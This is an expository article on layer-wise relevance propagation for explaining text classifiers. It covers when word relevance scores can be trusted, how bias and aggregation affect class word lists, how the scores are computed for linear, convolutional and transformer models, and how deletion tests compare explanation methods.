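# When relevance propagation explanations of a text classifier can be trusted: the role of classifier accuracy

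## Word relevance scores and the accuracy condition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a trained classifier. For a text classifier, which sorts documents into classes such as topics, LRP divides the classifier's score for a class among the document's words. Each word gets a relevance score, which is positive if the word counts for the class and negative if it counts against it. Researchers use these scores to find out why a classifier labelled a document as it did, and to list the words that characterise a whole class of documents. In 2017 a group of researchers in Berlin, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, wrote that such lists require a fairly accurate classifier, because otherwise the scores are meaningless.

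### How a text classifier works

*Text Classification* (Minneker, 2026) defines text classification as assigning predefined labels to documents. The labels may be topics, the sentiment of a film review, or "spam" and "not spam". Developers collect documents that already have the right label instead of writing sorting rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. For a new document, the classifier computes one score per class and, in the usual set-up, predicts the class with the highest score.

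The first step is to turn the document into numbers. The older method, the bag of words, is a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. It records how often each word occurs in the document and ignores word order. Raw counts favour words like "the", so many practitioners use tf-idf instead. In its common form, tf-idf multiplies a word's frequency in the document by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of log 1, or zero, and a word that occurs in 100 of them gets log 100, about 4.6.

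Word embeddings are the newer way to represent words. Each word becomes a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which a separate program has learned beforehand from a large body of unlabelled text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) compares this method with bag-of-words on a post about space. The word "weightlessness" did not occur in the training documents, so the bag-of-words classifier had no entry for it and ignored it. The embedding-based network still assigned it some relevance because its vector is similar to those of related words.

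Classifiers also differ in how they use the numbers. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes a linear classifier with a weight for each word and class, a vector of word counts, and a rule that picks the class with the highest score. Each word contributes its value times its weight, regardless of what else is in the document, so anyone can read off its contribution. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both work this way but use different training methods to set the weights.

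A neural network has further layers between the words and the class scores. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The best network of Arras and colleagues, a convolutional one, slides 800 filters along the text, each covering two words at a time. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter and computes the class scores from those 800 numbers. Such a network can respond to "not good" as a phrase. However, a word no longer has one fixed weight to read off, because its effect depends on its neighbours.

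Arras and colleagues trained and tested both kinds of classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to twenty internet discussion groups in roughly equal numbers. The collection is split by date into 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 held out for testing. A classifier's test accuracy is the share of the test posts it labels correctly. Guessing would get about 5 per cent right. The linear classifier reached 80.10 per cent and the best network 80.19.

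Some posts are held back from training to detect overfitting. The linear classifier fitted 70,631 weights per class, one for each word in its vocabulary, to 11,314 documents. With that many weights, training can match the labels through coincidences in the sample, such as a rare surname that occurs only in posts about space. Such coincidences raise accuracy on the training documents but don't help with new ones unless they recur there, so a gap between the two accuracies is a sign of overfitting.

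### What LRP puts on each word

LRP starts with the output score of one class, the target class, and passes it back through the network to the input words. At each step, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a rule known as conservation, apart from small losses in the practical formulas. Words with a positive score counted for the target class, and words with a negative score counted against it.

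Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, computed such scores for a network that reads film reviews word by word and sorts them into five grades of sentiment. For phrases of the type "not very good", with "negative" as the target class, the average scores were these:

| not | very | good |
|---|---|---|
| +2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 |

The negation contributes most to the "negative" decision, "good" counts strongly against it, and the three scores add up to a net 0.40 in favour of "negative". Each score is a mean over 1,745 phrases that share the same structure but use different negations, intensifiers and words of praise, so the words shown here are placeholders.

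Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find which pixels counted for or against a classifier's decision that an image shows, say, a cat. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a convolutional network trained on the newsgroup posts. LRP gives a score to each of the hundreds of components in a word's embedding, so they added up these scores to get one number per word.

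Collecting word relevance scores from many individual documents and ranking the words produces a word list for a class. In the 2016 preprint of *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, the list for the space newsgroup starts with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8), with "Mars" and "moon" a little further down. The accuracy condition applies to lists of this kind.

### Where the condition comes from

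Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, proposed a word cloud for each class as a quick way to see what an unfamiliar collection of documents contains. They compared three ways of choosing the words, one of which was to train a linear classifier and apply LRP to it. They cautioned that selecting words with LRP "only works if the classifier is fairly accurate", because otherwise "the trained weights and resulting scores are meaningless". A deep network could also be used in principle, they noted, but it takes much longer to train, while a linear classifier produces the words within minutes on a desktop computer. If a deep network clearly outperforms the linear classifier on a dataset, they recommended taking the words from the network.

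Horn and colleagues state this condition in two sentences of their methods section and give no figure for "fairly accurate". They return to it once, in the results. They had trained two linear classifiers on paragraphs from cancer research papers, one to recognise which of ten cancers a paper was about and one to recognise which part of the paper a paragraph came from. The accuracies were 95 and 89.8 per cent, which Horn and colleagues call fairly good and "a prerequisite for using LRP in the first place". They did not train a poor classifier for comparison, so the experiments do not show how low accuracy would affect the word list.

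The accuracy condition is a rule of thumb, but it has an obvious rationale. Training sets the weights to tell the classes apart. If the trained classifier can't do this, there is little reason to expect its largest weights to belong to the words that distinguish the classes.

Whether the accuracy condition applies depends on what the relevance scores are used for. Horn and colleagues define relevant words as features that distinguish one group of documents from others, which makes relevance a property of the texts. One of their three methods compares the share of a class's documents that contain a word with the share in the other classes. The accuracy condition does not apply to this method because it uses no classifier. They preferred it for exploring clusters of news articles, many of which were too small to train a classifier on. But they also recommend LRP for finding out why a classifier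 mislabelled a document, and in that case the scores are meaningful even though the classifier was wrong.

### What the classifier used, and what distinguishes the texts

The two recommendations are compatible because people use the same score to answer different questions. Someone inspecting a mislabelled document wants to know which words the classifier used, while someone making a word cloud wants to know which words distinguish the texts of the class.

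Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this distinction for Shapley values, another way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. One version of Shapley values gives credit only to inputs that the model uses, and a second also gives credit to inputs that correlate with those. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no importance, and the second gave it some because it correlates with the inputs the model had.

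Both answers are valid, but for different purposes. Chen and colleagues recommend the stricter version for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the model only as a tool. To test that case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the right answer. The version that spreads credit recovered more of the 40 than the stricter version did.

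As Arras and colleagues stress in their 2019 comparison, LRP and related methods use only one trained network and one document, without the training data or its statistics. Any information in an LRP score about the texts therefore comes through the classifier. Even a word that is a good indicator of the class gets no relevance if the classifier doesn't use it.

This route can fail at two points, and Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, name the kind of accuracy needed at each. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, and test accuracy is a common measure of it. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is enough to find out what the classifier used, but finding out what distinguishes the texts requires both. Murdoch and colleagues accept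 that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone audits a model, for instance for fairness.

Their warning is milder than that of Horn and colleagues. They write that information taken from a model that fits the data badly is "unlikely to be accurate", but that results from a model whose accuracy is just not very high may still be useful if one checks them by other means, such as a further experiment. This wording seems better because accuracy comes in degrees. A classifier that got 60 per cent of the newsgroup posts right would clearly have learned something about the twenty groups.

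Murdoch and colleagues also note that complicated models tend to predict better on complex data but are harder to describe. Following the advice to switch to a deep network can therefore improve predictive accuracy but lose some descriptive accuracy. In a linear classifier, each input contributes exactly its weight times its value to the score. A network's score can be divided among the inputs in many ways, and conservation does not determine which is right. Bach and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies conservation but still gives every input the same sign.

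Language researchers usually call descriptive accuracy "faithfulness". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the others, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. On their account, faithfulness has no accuracy condition. Wrong predictions should be as interpretable as correct ones, and a test of faithfulness should not involve the correct labels. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and critics can always find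 a counterexample.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a class word list can be trusted. "Spacecraft" and "orbit" look right at the top of the space list, but any reader could have supplied them without a classifier. According to Arras and colleagues, a counterintuitive pattern of scores may mean that the explanation method has misrepresented the classifier or that the classifier has made an error. In an unfamiliar collection, an odd word may also be a real marker of the class that the reader did not know about. Horn and colleagues remark that it is easy to guess which words will be frequent in classes named after cancers, but a dataset may just as well label its classes "C1" to "C23". A reader who starts from those labels cannot judge the list by eye and needs evidence that the classifier picked up a real difference between the classes. Test accuracy is the most readily available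 evidence of that, although a classifier can also score well by relying on a surname that happens to recur.

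## Computing the scores for a linear classifier

Horn and colleagues wrote their accuracy condition with a linear classifier in mind. For a linear classifier, LRP computes each word's score with one multiplication, so a reader can trace by hand how a word gets its score and where an error could enter.

### From class score to word scores

Besides the word weights, a linear classifier learns one extra number for each class, the bias. The bias is the score that the class would get for an empty document. For any other document, the class score is

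class score = bias + (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

Each value is a word's tf-idf value in that document. A word that does not occur has the value zero and adds nothing.

In the LRP rule that Arras and colleagues used in 2016, a neuron with relevance R passes on to input i the amount

R × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

leaving aside a small term that prevents division by zero. Here zᵢ is the input's weight times its value, plus an equal share of the bias. A linear classifier has a single layer, so R is the class score. The sum in the denominator is also the class score, because the weighted values and the shares of the bias add up to it. The two cancel, and each word keeps its own zᵢ:

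relevance of word i = (weightᵢ × valueᵢ) + share of the bias

Bach and colleagues remark that the linear case "is not a novelty". Their contribution was to extend the idea to classifiers with more layers.

Suppose a post contains only three different words and the target class is the space newsgroup. The numbers are invented, and the bias is 0.06.

| Word | Value | Weight | Weight × value | With a third of the bias |
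|---|---|---|---|---|
| system | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| orbit | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| doctor | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The contributions add up to 0.47, and the bias brings the class score to 0.53. "System" has the highest tf-idf value in the post, but "orbit" gets most of the relevance because its weight is much larger. Tf-idf values are never negative, so before the bias is added, a word counts against the class only if its weight is negative.

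### Why the division is exact

Setting only the value of "orbit" to zero lowers the class score by exactly 0.45. The score would fall by the same amount in any other document where "orbit" has the value 0.3. No part of the score depends on two words jointly, so LRP never has to split a joint effect between them.

Bach and colleagues constructed a rule to show that conservation is not enough. It divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores whether the contribution is positive or negative. In the example, "system" would get 0.08, "orbit" 0.38 and "doctor" 0.07. These also add up to 0.53, but "doctor" now appears to support the class although it lowered the score.

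Because the division is exact, a relevance score of 0.45 for "orbit" is the word's actual contribution to the classifier's score. If "orbit" had nothing to do with the class, the error would be in the weight the classifier learned, not in LRP. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, descriptive accuracy is complete, so only predictive accuracy can fall short. The classifier's accuracy is therefore the natural thing to check before using the scores to learn about the texts.

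LIME, an independent method, gives nearly the same scores. It deletes random words from a document many times, records the classifier's output for each shortened version and fits a simple linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that for a linear model on tf-idf values, LIME's score for a word is approximately the word's weight times its tf-idf value. LIME does not use the classifier's weights, so the agreement is some evidence that this product is the right quantity.

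However, this exactness applies only to the values that the classifier receives, and deleting a word from the text can change several of them at once. Arras and colleagues, for example, scale the tf-idf values of each document so that their squares add up to one. If a document has two words with values 0.6 and 0.8 and weights 1 and 0.5, and there is no bias, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.4 and the score is 1. Deleting the second word removes its contribution of 0.4, but the scaling raises the first word's value from 0.6 to 1, so the score is still 1. In a document with hundreds of words, removing one usually changes the scaling much less.

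The division also depends on the value used to represent a word's absence. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LRP compares each input with zero. Their own method, SHAP, compares it with the input's average over the data. For a linear model with independent inputs, a word's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If "system" had an average value of 0.45, its SHAP score would be 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.45), or 0.01, whereas its LRP score is 0.10. Both figures are correct, but the LRP score measures how much the word adds relative to a document that lacks it, and the SHAP score relative to a typical document.

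Finally, LRP divides the score of one class among the words, while the classifier's decision depends on a comparison between classes. Suppose "system" has a weight of 0.2 for the space group and 0.9 for the computer graphics group, and contributes 0.10 to the space score and 0.45 to the graphics score. Its relevance for space is positive, but it moves the decision 0.35 towards graphics. Subtracting one group's relevance scores from the other's shows how much each word moved the decision towards either group.

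### Where the bias goes

The bias does not belong to any word, so any way of dividing it is a convention. Horn and colleagues spread it over the whole vocabulary, while Arras and colleagues spread it over the words that occur in the document. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applies LRP to classifiers that recognise people by their walk. It instead treats the bias as a separate input that is always on and keeps its own relevance, so the real inputs get none of it.

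The table above follows Arras and colleagues and gives each of the three words 0.02. Their newsgroup vocabulary has 70,631 words, so the method of Horn and colleagues would give each word less than 0.000001. The three words in the post would then stay at 0.10, 0.45 and −0.08, and almost all of the 0.06 would go to words that are not in the post.

Within one document, both methods add the same amount to the score of every word present, so their ranking stays the same, but the sign of a score can change. In the three-word post, a word with a contribution of −0.01 would score +0.01 if it received 0.02 from the bias, and a reader would see the word as weak evidence for the class.

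The choice matters more when someone adds up the scores over many documents. In a class of 1,000 documents, each with 120 different words, a bias of 0.06 again gives each word present 0.0005 per document if it is divided among those words. A word that occurs in all 1,000 documents then gets 0.5 in total, and a word that occurs in 40 gets 0.02. The common word gets 25 times as much, whatever its weight. If the bias is divided among the whole vocabulary, every word gets the same tiny amount, and the ranking does not change.

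A negative bias has the opposite effect and moves common words down the list. The bias may well be negative when a classifier separates one newsgroup from nineteen others, since most documents do not belong to the target class. In either case, a summed list should use the vocabulary-wide division or leave the bias out. The lists published by Arras and colleagues do not have this problem because they do not add up scores.

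### From documents to a class word list

To make a class word list, Horn and colleagues take all documents that carry the label of the class, compute the relevance scores for that class and add them up word by word. A word's weight is the same in every document, so it can be moved outside the sum:

summed relevance = weight × (sum of the word's values in the documents of the class) + a constant

The simplest of the three methods that Horn and colleagues compare ranks words by the sum in brackets, which is their total tf-idf value in the class. The LRP list is therefore a frequency list that the classifier has reweighted, so a word needs both a substantial weight and a substantial presence in the class to reach the top.

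It would be simpler to rank the words by their weights alone. Horn and colleagues advise against this because a classifier may put a large weight on a word that clearly identifies a document but occurs in very few of them. Such a word does not represent the class. Suppose one word has a weight of 3.0 and occurs in a single document with the value 0.2, while another has a weight of 0.1 and occurs in 80 documents with the value 0.3:

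| Word | Weight | Documents | Value in each | Summed relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 3.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Common word | 0.1 | 80 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The rare word ranks first by weight, with thirty times the weight of the common word, but the common word ranks first by summed relevance, with four times as much. A large weight can also belong to a suppressor word, which has no connection with the class and only cancels noise in another word.

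Weights also cannot replace relevance scores for explaining a single document. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts LRP with sensitivity analysis, which measures how steeply the class score changes with each input. In a linear classifier, this steepness depends only on the weight, so sensitivity analysis ignores how prominent a word is in the document. Arras and colleagues compared the two methods on newsgroup posts, using the squared weight as the sensitivity score. For their linear classifier, both methods chose the same top word in 50.9 per cent of the posts and the same top two words in 23.1 per cent. Some of the disagreement arises because squaring gives a large negative weight the same score as an equally large positive one.

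For whole classes, Arras and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the word lists from the two methods. This need not contradict Horn and colleagues, because Arras and colleagues built their lists differently. They computed the scores in all test documents, whatever their label, and ranked each word by its highest score in any document. A word that is prominent in a single document can therefore top the list, as it can in a list ranked by weight. In their medicine list, the pronoun "she" came twentieth because one post used it 18 times. Their comparison does not test whether adding up the scores makes a better list than the weights do.

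### The fault in the sum

Adding up the scores prevents a rare word from dominating the list, but it favours common words with small weights. In the table above, the common word ranks highest with a weight of only 0.1. The sum is 2.4 whether the word is a mild but real sign of the class or occurs just as often in every other class and received a small positive weight by chance. Errors in a weight do not cancel out in the sum, because a linear classifier uses the same weight in every document. If the weight is slightly too high, the word receives a little too much relevance each time it occurs.

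How much tf-idf reduces the problem depends on the formula. Horn and colleagues use a logarithm that is zero for a word found in every document, so such a word can get relevance only from the bias. Arras and colleagues add one to the logarithm, so the factor never falls below one. They give this as part of the reason their linear classifier treated "the", "is" and "of" as highly relevant to medicine in a post about space. Even with the stricter formula, a word that occurs in a third of all documents has a factor of about 1.1, and its total relevance can be large.

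The same problem occurs with other explanation methods. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, warn that adding up noisy word scores can give a word like "the" a high total. Dividing the total by the number of occurrences removes the effect of frequency, and the appendix to *TopEx* (2023) offers this as an alternative to the traditional sum. But as Mor and colleagues point out, it promotes words that rarely occur. In the example above, dividing by the number of documents gives the rare word 0.6 and the common word 0.03, which restores the ranking by weight.

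A better correction, based on the SHAP formula of Lundberg and Lee, is to subtract a word's average value in the whole collection before multiplying by the weight. The sum then measures how much more prominent the word is in the class than elsewhere. Suppose the class has 100 documents and is one of ten classes of equal size. If the common word is equally frequent in all ten, its summed relevance falls from 2.4 to zero. If it occurs only in this class, the sum falls only to 2.16. Without the correction, the sum is 2.4 in both cases. The correction does not repair a wrong weight, so the list still depends on the classifier.

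### The cancer papers

The largest demonstration by Horn and colleagues shows that the summed list is useful but flawed. They downloaded a dataset of 11,049 research articles, each about one of ten types of cancer. A program used the articles' headings to label each paragraph as abstract, introduction, methods, results or discussion. They then drew 10,000 paragraphs at random from the almost 50,000 that were labelled. Each paragraph had a cancer type label for one linear SVM and a section label for the other.

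Horn and colleagues report accuracies of 95 per cent for cancer types and 89.8 per cent for paragraph types, but they do not describe how they divided the paragraphs between training and testing. If paragraphs from the same article were in both sets, the classifier could have benefited from wording it had already seen, and its accuracy on new articles might be somewhat lower than reported.

Horn and colleagues drew the results as word clouds of the highest-scoring words. For lung cancer, the cloud based on tf-idf totals included "patients", a word that is frequent in some paragraphs but does not help to tell one cancer from another. The LRP cloud seemed to them more characteristic of lung cancer, as did a third cloud based on counting how many documents of each class contain a word. Yet "patients" still ranked comparatively high in the LRP cloud, because its large tf-idf values made up for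 its low positive weight. The classifier had 95 per cent accuracy, so high accuracy does not remove this fault of the sum.

Unlike the other two methods, LRP also produced negative scores. In the lung cancer class, terms for other cancers, such as "breast cancer", counted against the class (the vocabulary included common two-word phrases as single entries). These terms may help a reader see what sets the class apart, but they describe what the classifier treats as evidence against lung cancer rather than what lung cancer papers are about.

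The word clouds for paragraph types contained words and phrases that scientists would expect, such as references to tables and figures for results sections and "our study" for discussions. Horn and colleagues judged all these clouds by eye, without measuring their quality. They also checked some words without a classifier, by counting how many paragraphs mention "brain", "man" or "woman". They found "brain" in most paragraphs about brain cancer and frequent references to women in those about breast cancer. A reader can do the same count for any doubtful word on a list.

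Horn and colleagues also scored one paragraph for both tasks. The paragraph, from the methods section of a lung cancer paper, lists the cell lines and chemicals that the researchers bought, with the suppliers' names. Both classifiers labelled it correctly, one as lung cancer and the other as methods. Different words counted for or against the label in each task because each classifier had learned its own weights. A word's relevance score is therefore meaningful only in relation to the classes that the classifier learned to separate.

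## Computing the scores for a neural network

In a linear classifier, a word's relevance score is its weight times its value, and the only choice is how to treat the bias. In a neural network, LRP has to divide the output score again at every layer, and researchers disagree about how to do this for some kinds of layer. A network's word scores can therefore be wrong even if the network has learned the right thing.

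### From words to a class score

The convolutional network that Arras and colleagues trained on the newsgroup posts has few enough layers to follow one by one. A program first cuts each post off after 400 words and replaces each remaining word with its embedding of 300 numbers, or with 300 zeros if it has no embedding. A post of 400 words or more becomes a grid of 300 by 400 numbers.

Each of the 800 filters in the next layer has 600 weights, one for each number in the embeddings of two neighbouring words. Its response to a pair of words is the weighted sum of these numbers plus a bias, or zero if that is negative. A full-length post has 399 pairs of neighbouring words, so each filter produces 399 responses. The network keeps only the largest, so it doesn't matter where in the post the pair that produced it appears.

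For each class, the output layer computes a score by taking a weighted sum of the 800 maxima and adding a bias. It is a linear classifier like the one in the previous section, except that its inputs are filter responses instead of words. A final formula can turn the scores into probabilities, but LRP starts from the scores themselves.

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a text consists of the words "orbit" and "the", and each word's embedding has two numbers. The network has no biases and two filters that each cover one word at a time.

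| Filter | Response to "orbit" (2, 1) | Response to "the" (0.5, 0) | Maximum | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, −1.8) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The class score is 6 − 0.5, or 5.5.

### Running LRP backwards

At the output layer, LRP uses the proportional rule from the linear case, so each filter's relevance equals its contribution, 6 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

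At the maximum, Arras and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule, which gives all of a filter's relevance to the word that produced its largest response. So the first filter's relevance of 6 goes to "orbit", and the second filter's −0.5 goes to "the".

The filters are weighted sums too, so LRP again divides their relevance among their inputs, the numbers of the embedding, in proportion to their contributions. The first filter's response to "orbit" was 2 + 1, so the 6 splits into 4 and 2. The −0.5 goes entirely to the first number of "the", because the second is zero. Adding up the relevance within each word gives the final scores, 6 for "orbit" and −0.5 for "the". They add up to 5.5, as conservation requires.

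In the real network a filter covers two words, so the relevance of a winning pair spreads over 600 numbers and both words get a share. A word that belongs to no winning pair gets no relevance. Arras and colleagues say this is why their network's explanations are sparse, with a few words carrying most of the relevance and the rest blank.

The full formula also contains a stabilising term, epsilon, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.01. Positive and negative contributions to a neuron may almost cancel, and dividing by a sum close to zero could produce enormous scores. For a neuron with n inputs, the rule is

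relevance of input i = R × (zᵢ + s/n) / (z₁ + … + zₙ + s),

where R and zᵢ have the same meaning as in the linear case and s is epsilon with the same sign as the sum of the contributions. In the miniature network, this changes the scores to about 5.99 and −0.49, which still add up to 5.5. Other versions of the formula put epsilon only in the denominator. The scores then add up to about 5.48, and the stabiliser absorbs the rest. A very large epsilon would spread the relevance evenly over all inputs, whatever they contributed.

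There is a shortcut for networks like this one, which have only weighted sums, maxima and the function that turns negative values into zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that the proportional rule then gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. The gradient measures how steeply the class score rises when the input increases slightly. In the miniature network, the gradient for both numbers of "orbit" is 2, and multiplying it by the embedding (2, 1) gives 4 and 2 again. Apart from biases and epsilon, LRP therefore treats the network as a linear classifier whose weights apply to only one document. In another document, a different word may supply the maximum, and the same word will have different weights.

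### Why the division is no longer exact

In the linear case, setting a word's value to zero lowers the class score by exactly the word's relevance, but this is not true here. If the embedding of "orbit" is set to zero, the first filter's maximum falls only to 0.5, the value for "the". The class score then drops by 5, from 5.5 to 0.5, although LRP gave "orbit" a relevance of 6. If the embedding of "the" is set to zero instead, the second filter's maximum becomes 0.2, the value for "orbit", and the score rises by 0.3 rather than 0.5.

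As before, conservation alone does not determine the scores. Some versions of LRP pass relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. In the miniature network, such a rule passes all 5.5 to the first filter and then to "orbit".

| | "orbit" | "the" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Positive contributions only | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Fall in the score if the word is deleted | 5 | −0.3 | 4.7 |

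The word "the" counts against the class under one rule but not under the other. The network and the text are the same in each row, so training cannot explain the difference. A strange word near the top of a network's list may be there because of the propagation rule, whereas in a linear classifier's list it points to a strange weight. Test accuracy cannot reveal the rule's effect because it depends only on the network's output.

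### The word-deletion tests

Since there are no exact scores to compare with, researchers test the scores by deleting words. If the scores are faithful, deleting the words with the highest scores should change the classifier's decision sooner than deleting other words.

In 2016, Arras and colleagues ran such a test on the 4,963 newsgroup test posts with at least 100 words. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero. In 2017, they extended the test to three networks, with filters that covered one, two or three words, and deleted up to 50 words per post. They compared LRP with random deletion and with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by its squared gradients.

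In one experiment, Arras and colleagues took posts that the network had labelled correctly and deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis and slowest with random deletion. It fell more steeply in the networks with wider filters. They suggest that, in those networks, deleting a word also makes its neighbours less clear to the classifier.

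The other two experiments used posts that the network had labelled wrongly. Accuracy on these posts starts at zero and can only rise, so the test is how much faster it rises than with random deletion. Accuracy rose most when the words deleted were those with the most negative LRP scores for the true class or, in the other experiment, those with the highest scores for the wrongly chosen class. LRP had thus found the words behind the mistakes, which supports using it to inspect documents that a network mislabels.

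Arras and colleagues found that deleting the words sensitivity analysis scored lowest worked worse than deleting words at random. Squared gradients are never negative, so the lowest scores belong to words with almost no influence, not to words that count against the class. In the miniature network, sensitivity analysis would give "orbit" a score of 8 and "the" a score of 4.24, which doesn't show that "the" lowered the class score.

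This made it a weak baseline. In these networks LRP is close to gradient times input, so the tests mainly show that multiplying the gradient by the input and keeping the sign helps. They do not compare LRP with a different way of dividing the score. The network also receives zeros for any word without an embedding, so setting embeddings to zero is not entirely artificial. But a post with 50 such words out of 100 is unlike most training posts, which may account for some of the change in accuracy.

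Deletion tests remain a standard way to compare explanation methods. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) removed between 10 and 90 per cent of a text, starting with the most relevant words in one test and the least relevant in another. Their method beat three older versions of LRP on a text classifier. However, it uses a deletion test to choose among candidate explanations, so some of its success on such tests comes from that selection.

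### What transformers add

Most recent language models, and many text classifiers, are transformers rather than convolutional networks like the one from 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly updates a vector for each token using the vectors of the other tokens.

The network updates each token's vector through a step called attention. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, which gives a match score for each. A function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

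Attention is difficult for LRP because it multiplies a weight by a value, both of which depend on the text, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for the product between them. This difficulty doesn't arise in a linear layer, where the weights are fixed after training and only the inputs vary.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector, as the main reasons for unreliable explanations of transformers. It treats the attention weights as constants, as if they were ordinary trained weights, so all relevance goes to the values. It also treats the number by which normalisation divides a vector as a constant. Later papers call this version CP-LRP.

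*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives half of the relevance to the value and half to the attention weight. The weight's half passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can also get relevance for directing attention. Achtibat and colleagues found their rules more faithful than the alternatives in tests on several language models and image transformers.

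An invented example shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.8 and 0.2, their values are 5 and 10, and the match scores that produce the weights are 1.39 and 0. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and its relevance is also 6.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP: relevance of the values | 4 | 2 |
| AttnLRP: relevance of the values | 2 | 1 |
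| AttnLRP: relevance of the match scores | −0.55 | 0 |

The first token's match score gets negative relevance because more attention to that token would have left less for the second, which has the larger value. Under AttnLRP, the softmax receives 3 units of relevance from the attention weights but passes a total of −0.55 back to the match scores.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this loss in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Softmax produces non-zero weights even when all match scores are zero, so it behaves partly like a bias, and biases also absorb relevance. They also suggest checking an LRP program by setting all biases to zero and confirming that the word scores add up to the model's output.

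Transformers also need information about word order, because attention alone treats a text as an unordered set of tokens. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding, while others rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), earlier rules for transformers passed no relevance to this information, which violates conservation when the model adds position vectors to the embeddings.

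Their rules assign a share of the relevance to position. If a model adds a position vector to the embedding, the rules divide the relevance between the two in proportion. If it rotates the queries and keys, the rules collect relevance for the rotation in every layer. They tested the rules on LLaMa 2, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In one test, the error was 6.5 with the new rules and 7.6 with AttnLRP. Using relevance from positions alone gave an error of 6.8, so position clearly affects the model's output.

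Bakish and colleagues combine the shares into one score per token by adding up only the positive ones. No token can then get a negative score, so readers of a class word list can't see which words counted against the class.

### Which rule is right

Arras and colleagues compared the two attention rules in 2025 on a task where the relevant word is known. They gave language models about 29,000 sentences that required choosing between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether each method gave high relevance to the verb's subject. They also tested ALTI-Logit, another method that divides a model's output among the tokens. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, for one model from each of three families.

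| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP far outperformed the other methods on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both ALTI-Logit and the older LRP rule. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference in ranking, since the models have mostly similar components. Gradient times input, which is nearly the same as LRP in the convolutional network, did no better than random scores on GPT-2. LRP's success on the newsgroup network is therefore little evidence that it works on a transformer.

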